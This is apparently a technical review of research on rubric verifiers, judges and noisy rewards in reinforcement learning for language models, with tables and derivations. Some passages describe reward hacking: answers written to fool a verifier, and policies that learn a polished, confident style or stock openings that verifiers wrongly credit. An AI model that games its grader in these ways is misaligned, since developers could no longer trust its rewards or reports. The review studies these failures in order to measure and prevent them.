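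All the policies in the study trained with the improved verifier, so the study doesn't show how the extra 7 points affected them. Its main comparison tested a new method in which the policy writes its own rubric before it answers, and the verifier checks the answer against both that rubric and the dataset's. A Qwen3-8B policy trained this way averaged 57.9 on three instruction-following benchmarks. A policy that also wrote its own rubric, but was rewarded only for meeting the dataset's, averaged 56.8. The best ordinary policy, which wrote no rubric and trained on the dataset's, averaged 54.0.

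The ordinary rubric-trained policies are more informative about the verifier. Yu, Xu and colleagues trained four such policies, at two sizes, each with and without reasoning before the answer. Two of the benchmarks, IFEval and the harder IFBench, use programs to check answers, so the training verifier's errors can't affect the scoring. All four policies improved on IFEval during reinforcement learning, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, but three lost 2.4 to 3.8 points on IFBench. IFBench has about 300 prompts, so each drop amounts to between 7 and 11 answers. A policy trained with a verifier that scores 93% on a fixed test can evidently improve on one set of checkable instructions and get worse on another.

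The largest reported improvement in a verifier comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They built a verifier to grade answers to questions about images. To label their data, they had several frontier models grade a set of sample answers and took the median grade for each criterion. They then compared three versions of the verifier on 1,000 held-out examples.

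| Version | Chose the right kind of check | Correct on extracted values | Correct on judgement calls | Correct per criterion overall | Whole rubric correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 82.0% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Trained to imitate the labels | 100% | 96.1% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 95.0% | 87.3% |

Agreement per criterion rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, but part of that gain came from teaching the model to fill in a complicated output form. The prompted version often chose the wrong kind of check, which counted as an error however well it understood the answer. Imitation produced nearly all of the gain, and reinforcement learning added 0.7 points per criterion. The labels came from models, so 95.0% is the rate of agreement with those models. Yu, Wang and colleagues trained their policies only with the finished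 verifier, so they did not measure how the 23-point gain affects a policy.

### Leaving part of the check to a program

The "kind of check" in the last table refers to the central idea of Huawei's method, RLR3, which is to treat criteria that a program could check differently from those that need judgement. Many rubrics mix the two. Suppose a question shows a photograph of a station clock and asks whether a passenger has missed the 4:30 train. One criterion might be that the answer reads the clock as 4:35, and another that it explains why the passenger is late.

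For the clock reading, a language model extracts the time stated in the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The same language model grades the explanation 0, 0.5 or 1. A program checked about 61% of the criteria in the verifier's test set. It could compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes drawn on an image.

RLR3 hides the correct values from the language model when it is extracting, because the model might otherwise copy the correct time instead of the time in the answer. It hides the image in both cases, because the model might otherwise read the clock itself and credit an answer that never gave the time. The rubric writer also can't turn a complex judgement into a yes-or-no value for the program to check, because the language model would then be making the judgement.

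To test these precautions, the team wrote 1,000 abnormal answers, 250 each of four kinds, and measured how often the verifier wrongly gave them credit.

| Version of the verifier | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
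| Unrestricted access, including correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program, model judges everything | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The last four columns are false-positive rates, so lower is better. The version without a program is the most accurate on ordinary answers, by 0.3 points, and a developer who looked only at that column would choose it. But it is also more likely to accept a response that has no final answer or one designed to be wrongly accepted. With 250 answers of each kind, gaps of three or four points are only suggestive, but they all run in the same direction.

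This weakness is hard to detect with ordinary test answers because few of them are abnormal. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers lack a final answer. A false-positive rate that is 3.6 points higher on those answers raises the overall error rate by only 0.04 points, which no reasonable test would detect. If training rewarded such answers until they made up half of all answers, the same weakness would add 1.8 points of error. The audit tested verifiers on answers written for the purpose and didn't train a policy with each version, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

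The team compared complete methods by training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, with either exact checks of the final answer or RLR3's rubric rewards. Both methods used the same three collections of questions. The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks.

| Training questions | Exact check of the final answer | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
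| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

RLR3 did better on every collection, though not on every benchmark. With the DeepVision questions, it raised the score on one mathematics test from 73.9 to 79.6 and lowered another from 80.0 to 76.4. Most of the benchmarks use fixed scoring rules, so these differences don't depend on the training verifier's judgments. But the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same 15 benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores.

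The comparison also changed several things at once. One policy received a reward for its final answer alone, and the other for about three criteria per question. RLR3 gives a reward of zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so good style can't make up for a wrong result. It also widens small differences in a criterion's score within each group of rollouts. If two transcriptions of a document both pass, with similarity scores of 0.90 and 0.99, they count as 0.5 and 1. Any of these changes could explain a gain of one or two points. Using a program to grade some criteria can't explain the gain, since the baseline used a program too.

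### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

A perfect verifier can still give bad rewards if it applies a bad rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much the rubric affects judges that choose the better of two answers. They took 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer is often better presented. A model wrote several rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated them.

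| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Highly rated rubric | Poorly rated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A random rubric made almost no difference, while a poor one pushed both judges' accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The ratings somewhat overstate the contrast, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, and a rubric that does this naturally leads the judge to the right choice. Even so, the judges clearly followed bad criteria when given them.

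Kawabata and Sugawara used this effect to train both models. Their method, C2, needs only a set of answer pairs with the better one marked. It starts with the judge's margin, which measures how strongly the judge favours the correct answer:

margin = log(probability of choosing the correct answer) − log(probability of choosing the wrong one)

The method then samples 16 rubrics per pair and calculates the margin with each. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric. It counts as misleading if its margin is negative and lower than the margin without one. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a 40% chance without a rubric. The margin is then log(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or −0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 48% doesn't count as helpful, because the judge would still choose wrongly. One that raises it to 60% is helpful, and one that lowers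 it to 30% is misleading.

The rubric writer learns to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair over the most misleading one. The judge learns to choose the better answer and to classify the rubric as trustworthy or not. If it labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one. This makes it less vulnerable to bad rubrics. As the share of poorly rated rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 73% to 52% for an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, but only from 76% to 70% for the C2 judge. The misleading examples mattered more than any other part of the method. Removing them lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks by 3.6 points for Tulu3 and 2.8 for Qwen3.

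To test whether a better judge produced a better policy, the researchers had each judge pick winners and losers among a policy's own answers, then trained the policy on those picks with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes the winners more likely relative to the losers and needs no numerical reward. The table below compares C2 with a judge that reasons before choosing but has no rubric. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a model judge prefers the policy's answers to those of a fixed competitor.

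| Base model | Judge accuracy, four benchmarks | Judge accuracy, RM-Bench | Policy, AlpacaEval | Policy, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 55.0 → 58.3 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 19.0 → 25.0 | 21.3 → 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 → 78.5 | 81.3 → 87.8 | 38.2 → 40.9 | 71.8 → 74.6 |

The paper's two headline gains, 6.5 points on RM-Bench and 6.0 on AlpacaEval, come from different models. Qwen3's judge gained the 6.5 points, while its policy gained 2.7 on AlpacaEval. Tulu3's policy gained the 6.0 points, although its judge barely improved on RM-Bench. Both policies improved along with their judges, but the larger gain in judge accuracy came with the smaller gain in the policy. Kawabata and Sugawara think this is because Qwen3's answers are more alike, which leaves a better judge less to choose between. Tulu3's policy may also have gained more because it started out much weaker and had more room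 to improve.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained a rubric writer and a judge on answer pairs, using a method called Rubric-ARM. Both models start from Qwen3-8B and first imitate examples of rubrics and judgements. They then take turns at reinforcement learning, each training while the other stays fixed. The judge earns a reward for choosing the correct answer, and the rubric writer earns one when the judge chooses correctly with its rubric. The judge trains first because a rubric writer can't learn much from a judge whose choices are close to random. Reversing the order lowered the judge's average accuracy from 74.8 to 72.4.

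A prompted Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 58.9 on the benchmarks. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned both tasks by imitation alone, averaged 70.1, and Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore came with imitation, as it did for the Huawei verifier.

Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rounds of DPO, using either Rubric-RM or Rubric-ARM to choose the winners.

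| Policy benchmark | Trained with Rubric-RM | Trained with Rubric-ARM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.4 | 80.8 | 1.4 |
| IFBench | 33.7 | 35.4 | 1.7 |
| InfoBench | 83.3 | 85.0 | 1.7 |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, average | 51.3 | 53.4 | 2.1 |
| WildBench | 54.0 | 55.7 | 1.7 |
| Creative writing | 38.8 | 39.3 | 0.5 |

This is the closest any of these studies came to the direct test, because only the source of the preferences changed, while the policy and training method stayed the same. Training with a judge that was 4.7 points more accurate produced a policy that scored 0.5 to 2.1 points higher on every benchmark. The gains are small and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs, but six results in the same direction are more persuasive than one. The rubrics changed along with the judge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better grader from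 that of better criteria.

The result also held under GRPO, with a reward based on how each rollout compared with a standard answer from the same policy. The starting model averaged 46.8 on measures of instruction following and preference. Training with RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length without Rubric-ARM's rubrics, raised this to 52.3, and training with Rubric-ARM raised it to 55.4. The 7B versions of RM-R1 averaged about 60 on the judge benchmarks. If one of them supplied the rewards, the two judges differed by about 13 to 15 points in accuracy, and the policies trained with them differed by about 3 points.

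### A critic that chooses what to check

All the rubrics so far were complete before grading began. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full list of criteria with a critic, a language model that reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An outside check, called a validator, then determines whether the critic is right. For a biography, the critic might point to a date of birth, and the validator would look it up on Wikipedia. For a computer program, the critic proposes a test.

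An answer meets every criterion only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. So if a critic always found a real fault when there was one, a single check would give the same all-or-nothing reward as checking the full list. The critic and the policy train against each other. The critic is rewarded when the validator confirms a fault, and otherwise the policy is rewarded.

Training with the critic took far fewer checks. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of its facts were correct after training with the critic, which used 77,000 checks, compared with 86.7% after training with a method that checked every fact and used 439,000. In coding, the policy trained with the critic averaged 56.6 across the benchmarks and needed 192,000 test runs. A policy trained on the existing test suites averaged 55.9 after 7.86 million runs, although it also used about 22,000 problems instead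 of 2,000.

Wu and colleagues also varied the quality of the supervision, with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Critic, with a validator that answers at random | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Critic that never changes | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic that trains along with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

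A validator that answers at random has a J of zero, and training with it left the policy slightly worse than before. This confirms that some accuracy is necessary, but the experiment compared random verdicts only with highly accurate ones and did not test the intermediate accuracies where most verifiers fall.

The policy trained with a fixed critic had the highest share of correct facts, by 0.8 points, because it wrote shorter biographies. It gave about four fewer correct facts than the policy whose critic kept learning. Which policy is better depends on whether readers want more information or fewer errors, and a single score does not show this tradeoff.

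In coding, the fixed critic became less useful as the policy adapted to it. The share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the policy trained with the fixed critic scored 92.1% and the other scored 93.3%, a difference of two problems. The drop in the fixed critic's hit rate is the more interesting result because it directly shows an unchanged grader losing accuracy as the policy changes.

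### Criteria per call, reasoning and cost

Grading one criterion at a time takes many more verifier calls than grading against the whole rubric at once. With 16 rollouts per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, as in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, each prompt takes 120 calls instead of 16. Pan and colleagues found that single-criterion calls raised accuracy on disputed items, but the policies in the Gunjal experiments did at least as well with one call per answer. The one-call method also let the verifier weigh the criteria itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading criteria separately. Still, the result suggests that a developer should test whole-rubric grading before adopting single-criterion grading.

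The trained verifiers in *Think-with-Rubrics* and RLR3 grade all criteria in one pass but return a separate verdict on each. A developer can therefore see which criteria the verifier gets wrong, which a single score from 1 to 10 would hide. Grading in one pass risks letting an error on one criterion affect others, but errors clustered only slightly in the Huawei results. With about three criteria per rubric and 95.0% accuracy on each, independent errors would leave 85% of rubrics without a mistake, and the actual figure was 87.3%.

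Longer reasoning didn't reliably make judges more accurate. Xu and colleagues list the time that various judges took to process 100 prompts. Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds and Rubric-RM took 105, because Rubric-RM wrote longer rubrics. Three 7B judges that reason at length took between 171 and 260 seconds and averaged only 58 to 62 on the benchmarks, against 74.8 for Rubric-ARM. These results show that a short judgement guided by a good rubric can beat a long one without it. They don't show what happens when the same verifier reasons for longer, because the judges also differ in their training and the times for the reasoning judges came from an earlier paper.

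Repeated judgements helped, but less than better training. Taking a majority vote over five judgements raised Rubric-RM from 70.1 to 73.0, still below a single judgement from Rubric-ARM. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as an ordinary reasoning judge, because it writes a rubric and sometimes judges twice. When Kawabata and Sugawara spent the same token budget on extra votes from the ordinary judge, C2 still scored about two or three points higher.

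Another drawback of judges that compare answers is that they can give GRPO coarse rewards. Rubric-ARM compares each rollout with a standard answer twice, in both orders, to cancel any preference for whichever answer comes first. The rollout gets half a point for each win, so its reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Many rollouts will therefore tie, which gives GRPO less training signal. A rubric with ten weighted criteria takes about the same compute in a single pass and can separate answers much more finely.

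### Accuracy gains and training gains side by side

An entry marked "gap" means that the study's comparison did not isolate that effect.

| Choice | Change in verifier accuracy | Change in trained model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rubric to a verifier that gives one score (Gunjal and colleagues) | Higher for every size of judge | 23.9% → 35.9% on part of HealthBench | Moderate: a large gain, partly due to reference answers |
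| Ask for a verdict on each criterion instead of one score (Gunjal and colleagues) | Gap | Slightly worse | Weak: the weighting changed too |
| Fine-tune a verifier on human verdicts (He and colleagues) | Better than prompted models, by the authors' account | +6.7 points on AdvancedIF for the whole system | Weak for the verifier alone |
| Distil a large verifier into a small one (Yu, Xu and colleagues) | 86.3% → 93.2% | Gap | Good for accuracy, none for training |
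| Train a verifier on labels from several models (Yu, Wang and colleagues) | 71.7% → 95.0% | Gap | Good for agreement with those models, none for training |
| Let a program check extracted values (Yu, Wang and colleagues) | 95.3% → 95.0% on ordinary answers; false positives on deceptive ones 21.2% → 18.0% | Gap; the full method gained 0.8 to 1.7 points | Moderate for false positives, none for training |
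| Train rubric writer and judge in turns (Xu and colleagues) | 70.1 → 74.8 | +0.5 to +2.1 points on six benchmarks | Moderate: same policy and method, but rubrics and judge both changed |
| Teach the judge to reject bad rubrics (Kawabata and Sugawara) | Tulu3 55.0 → 58.3; Qwen3 74.7 → 78.5 | AlpacaEval: Tulu3 +6.0, Qwen3 +2.7 | Moderate: two models agree on direction but not on size |
| Keep training the critic alongside the policy (Wu and colleagues) | Tests that expose real errors: 33.9% → over 39% | HumanEval 92.1% → 93.3%; correct facts 82.5% → 81.7% | Weak: small and mixed differences |

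## Calculating what grading errors do to the training signal

Many entries in the table above are blank because nobody ran the experiment, but part of the answer can be calculated. If a verifier's errors are random, its false positive and false negative rates determine how much of the reward signal remains. Error rates measured before training can be badly misleading if the errors depend on some feature of the answers.

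### One pass/fail verdict

Take a task with a single criterion. A right answer has a true reward of 1 and a wrong answer has a true reward of 0. A wrong answer still passes at the false-positive rate, and a right answer passes at a rate that is higher by J (recall minus the false-positive rate), so:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6. Right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers receive 0.2, so the errors narrow the gap from 1 to 0.6.

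When this verifier grades one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt, there are three possible outcomes:

- **The right answer scores higher**: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time
- **They tie**: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%
- **The wrong answer scores higher**: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

The difference between wins and losses is 60 points, which is J again. This holds for any pair of error rates.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and errors change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers in a large group:

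advantage gap = J ÷ √(observed pass rate × (1 − observed pass rate))

For the verifier with 20% errors, the formula gives these results:

| Answers truly right | Gap without errors | Gap with 20% errors | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 51% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 1.4 | 31% |

The same verifier damages the training signal more on hard prompts. When nearly every answer is wrong, a perfect verifier passes only the rare right answer, while a noisy one also passes a fifth of the wrong answers. The damage is equally large on very easy prompts, because false negatives make the rare wrong answer harder to distinguish from the right ones.

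### When learning reverses

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the course of training. If *b* is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, then:

change in *b* per step = −(learning rate) × (J ÷ σ) × *b*² × (1 − *b*)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way *b* moves. If J is positive, *b* falls towards zero and the policy ends up always right. If J is zero, *b* has no tendency to move. If J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse until it is always wrong. Among verifiers with a positive J, a less accurate one slows training but doesn't change the end point. The paper's title calls the speed "rate" and the end point "fate". Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The table shows that the slowdown can be greater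 on prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong.

The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- **Random errors.** Every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, and every right answer has the same chance of failing.
- **Small steps and large groups.** Real groups have perhaps 8 or 16 answers, which adds random fluctuations that shrink with the square root of the group size.
- **Some right answers to begin with.** If the policy never answers a prompt correctly, even a perfect verifier has nothing to reinforce.
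- **No penalty for leaving the starting model.**

The last assumption matters in practice because many developers use such a penalty, known as a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so a noisy verifier now changes the end point as well as the speed. Suppose the policy starts out right half the time, and the penalty would let it reach 80% with perfect rewards. For a verifier with 20% errors, their equation gives an end point of about 71%. When J is negative, the policy still gets worse than the starting model, but the penalty keeps it from collapsing completely.

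To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, without a KL penalty. They ran unit tests on each program, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting and scored the policy by the share of 594 other problems it solved at the first attempt. The starting model solved 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
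|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction where the equation predicts. The runs did not test the claim about a common end point, because they stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would finish.

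The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation implies. A J so close to zero should change the policy slowly, yet the policy lost nearly all its ability in the time it took to gain two or three points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of zero even if they are correct so far, which lowers J further. The experiment included only one negative value of J, so it is better evidence that a boundary exists than of how fast training deteriorates beyond it.

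In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, so J alone doesn't determine how much grading errors hurt training. The formula for the advantage gap explains the difference. For a prompt that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, the gap is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. With groups of eight, as in these runs, many groups contain no pass, so the gap is only about 25% larger with false negatives.

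Once the policy gets most answers right, false negatives become more harmful than false positives, because the few wrong answers are mixed in with many right ones that the verifier rejected by chance. The verifier's decision threshold should therefore be stricter on prompts the policy usually fails and more lenient on prompts it usually passes.

### From one verdict to a rubric

A rubric averages many verdicts, which reduces noise if their errors are independent. Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria and the verifier is wrong on each one 20% of the time. If the error rates are the same for every criterion, the expected reward is again the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. A single verdict has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the average of 12 has a standard deviation of 0.4 ÷ √12, or about 0.12.

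Suppose one answer truly meets eight criteria and another meets six. The better answer scores higher 64% of the time, ties 17% and scores lower 19%. It scores lower far more often than the right answer did in the pass/fail example because the true difference is now only a sixth of the scale. Rubrics allow finer comparisons, but grading errors reverse the finest ones most easily.

The benefit of averaging disappears if the errors coincide. Consider an answer that meets all 12 criteria and a verifier that either reads the whole answer correctly or misreads it and fails everything. The reward is 1 in 80% of gradings and 0 in the other 20%, so its standard deviation is 0.4, the same as for a single verdict. Between these extremes the standard deviation is:

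0.4 × √((1 + 11 × correlation) ÷ 12)

A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors that any two criteria add to the score raises the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.17. Correlated mistakes don't always add up in this way, because false positives and false negatives can partly offset each other when an answer meets some criteria and not others.

Unequal weights also reduce how well a rubric averages out grading errors. The effective number of criteria is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. A rubric with one criterion worth 6 points and nine worth 1 point each has a total weight of 15 and a sum of squares of 45, so its ten criteria average out errors only as well as five equally weighted ones would.

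A verifier can also make the same error on different answers. This is often harmless because an error shared by every rollout in a group cancels out, as in the warfarin example. A verifier that always credits a criterion therefore cannot push the policy in the wrong direction on that criterion, but the policy also learns nothing about it.

An error cancels out like this only when it adds the same amount to every reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studies deliberately corrupted coding rewards, including an error that flips every test result for every rollout in a group. Each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, so the best answer gets the lowest reward and every advantage changes sign. If this happens to 20% of groups, a rollout's advantage is on average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its correct value.

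Independent errors at the same 20% rate can do more damage than whole-group flips. On a pass/fail prompt that the policy gets right 5% of the time, independent errors leave 31% of the signal, while whole-group flips leave 60%. Independent errors also create grade differences between equally good answers, which whole-group flips do not. Two verifiers with identical error rates can therefore give the policy different training signals, even when all their errors are random.

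### Errors that follow a feature of the answer

Random errors do relatively little harm because they don't consistently reward any particular kind of wrong answer. A wrong answer that passes by chance becomes a little more likely, but similar answers usually fail, and over many rollouts those failures outweigh the chance pass. This doesn't hold if the verifier makes the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, because the policy can learn to produce that feature.

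Suppose a verifier passes right answers 80% of the time, whatever their style. It passes plainly written wrong answers 10% of the time, but passes wrong answers with a polished, confident summary 90% of the time. Before training, one in eight of the wrong answers is polished. The false-positive rate is then:

0.875 × 10% + 0.125 × 90% = 20%

On a fixed test set, this verifier has the same error rates and J of 0.6 as the one with random errors. In training, however, polished wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for right answers, so they increase faster than right answers do. As their share of wrong answers grows, the false-positive rate rises and J falls, reaching zero when the share is seven-eighths and becoming negative beyond that. Larger groups and longer training only help the policy find the polished style sooner.

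Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write this problem as an extra term in the average training update. The term is the covariance, among answers with the same true reward, between the verdict and the direction in which an answer pushes the policy. It is zero when errors are random, but when the verdict depends on style, it pushes the policy towards the favoured style. Developers can look for it by checking whether superficial features predict which wrong answers pass. One such feature is a stock opening phrase about solving the problem step by step, for which Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8%.

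### Correcting the rewards

If the errors are random and their rates are known, it seems natural to correct the rewards before training on them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction applies the formula for correcting a pass rate to each verdict:

corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Their forward correction reweights each answer in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. A passing answer gets a weight equal to that rate, and a failing answer gets the rate minus 1. The table applies both to the verifier with 20% errors. The last column gives the advantages in a group where three of eight answers pass.

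| Reward | Pass | Fail | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer | Advantages after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.29 and −0.77 |
| Backward | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1.29 and −0.77 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.29 and −0.77 |

The backward correction recovers the true reward on average. The forward correction has no effect on right answers on average and makes wrong ones less likely. But both corrections only shift or rescale the verdicts. Ordinary GRPO standardises rewards, which undoes those changes, so it trains the same policy with or without the corrections.

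A method that doesn't standardise needs neither correction to get the direction of the update right, because the uncorrected reward is, on average, J times the true reward plus a constant, and the constant has no average effect on the update. The backward correction restores the size of the update, which matters if a KL penalty opposes it, but it also multiplies the random errors by 1 ÷ J, or 1.67 in this example.

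Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that standardising rewards cancels their corrections, and their implementation omits that step. For the backward correction, they subtract the average reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights unchanged. These choices change training in ways that have little to do with error rates. For example, if all eight answers in a group fail, the forward method makes all of them less likely, while GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

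Their experiments trained small models on mathematics problems. With artificial errors (10% false positives and 20% false negatives), uncorrected training did much worse than training on clean rewards, and both corrections recovered most of the difference. The forward correction also tolerated wrong estimates of the false-negative rate. The backward correction did worse when the team overestimated the error rates, because overestimates make its divisor too small.

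Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected artificial errors, but stayed at about 74% with either correction. At a J of 0.7, random errors should only slow training, and slower training is a hard way to explain a 30-point loss on questions outside the training subject. The loss looks more like a result of unstable training, which leaving out the standardisation might have prevented.

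Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction on real grading errors. Their grader was a program that compared each final answer with an answer key, and such a program can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. They sent a sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language-model verifier, and estimated the false-negative rate during training from the share of rejections TinyV overturned. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

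| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Program | 31.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 32.1 | 29.6 |
| Program, with appeals to TinyV | 30.1 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
| Program, with appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than the program alone. Appeals alone lowered the score for two of the three models, although the paper describes them as a modest but reliable improvement. Overturning rejections can replace false negatives with false positives, and the results suggest that this did more harm than good here. The correction's gains were also less consistent when each model had eight attempts at a problem, with the program alone doing slightly better for two of four models.

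The uncorrected runs appear to have used GRPO's usual standardisation, while the corrected runs dropped it, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction. A cleaner test would train a third policy on uncorrected verdicts without standardisation. If it did as well as the corrected policies, the error-rate correction would have contributed little.

### Accurate rewards that barely differ

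A policy can learn slowly even when its reward has no errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which give each answer a score instead of checking criteria, and defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. A model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but training a policy to maximise that score pushes it only very weakly towards the best answer.

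They express this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to write. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the time it takes to raise the average true reward by a chosen amount:

minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If one reward model's scores for a policy's answers are spread a tenth as widely as another's, their variance is a hundredth as large, and the minimum training time is 4.6 times as long. The proof uses the fact that the gradient training follows is nearly zero when likely answers get almost the same score. Razin and colleagues also show that this gradient can't grow quickly.

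Two further theorems follow from this. The first is that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly but gives a very high score to one good answer. The second is that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. Suppose solutions A and B are both good, and one model rewards only A while the other rewards only B. A policy that sometimes writes A and almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. Another policy that starts out equally good can learn faster from the second.

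The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the two about choosing reward models also assume a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer. More importantly for rubric training, they apply to unstandardised rewards. GRPO standardises rewards, so it would give 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. With yes-or-no criteria, exact ties are a more likely problem than small differences. Even a perfect verifier can't break ties if all the rollouts meet the same criteria, so the developer would need a different policy or rubric.

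In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward and trained five reward models to imitate it on different mixtures of answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows two of the five imitations and the two perfectly accurate rewards, ArmoRM and its compressed version, all on a common scale.

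| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation trained only on the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Imitation trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 0.256 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imitation worked better than ArmoRM itself. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imitations and in some cases began to fall, so the advantage of high variance was temporary.

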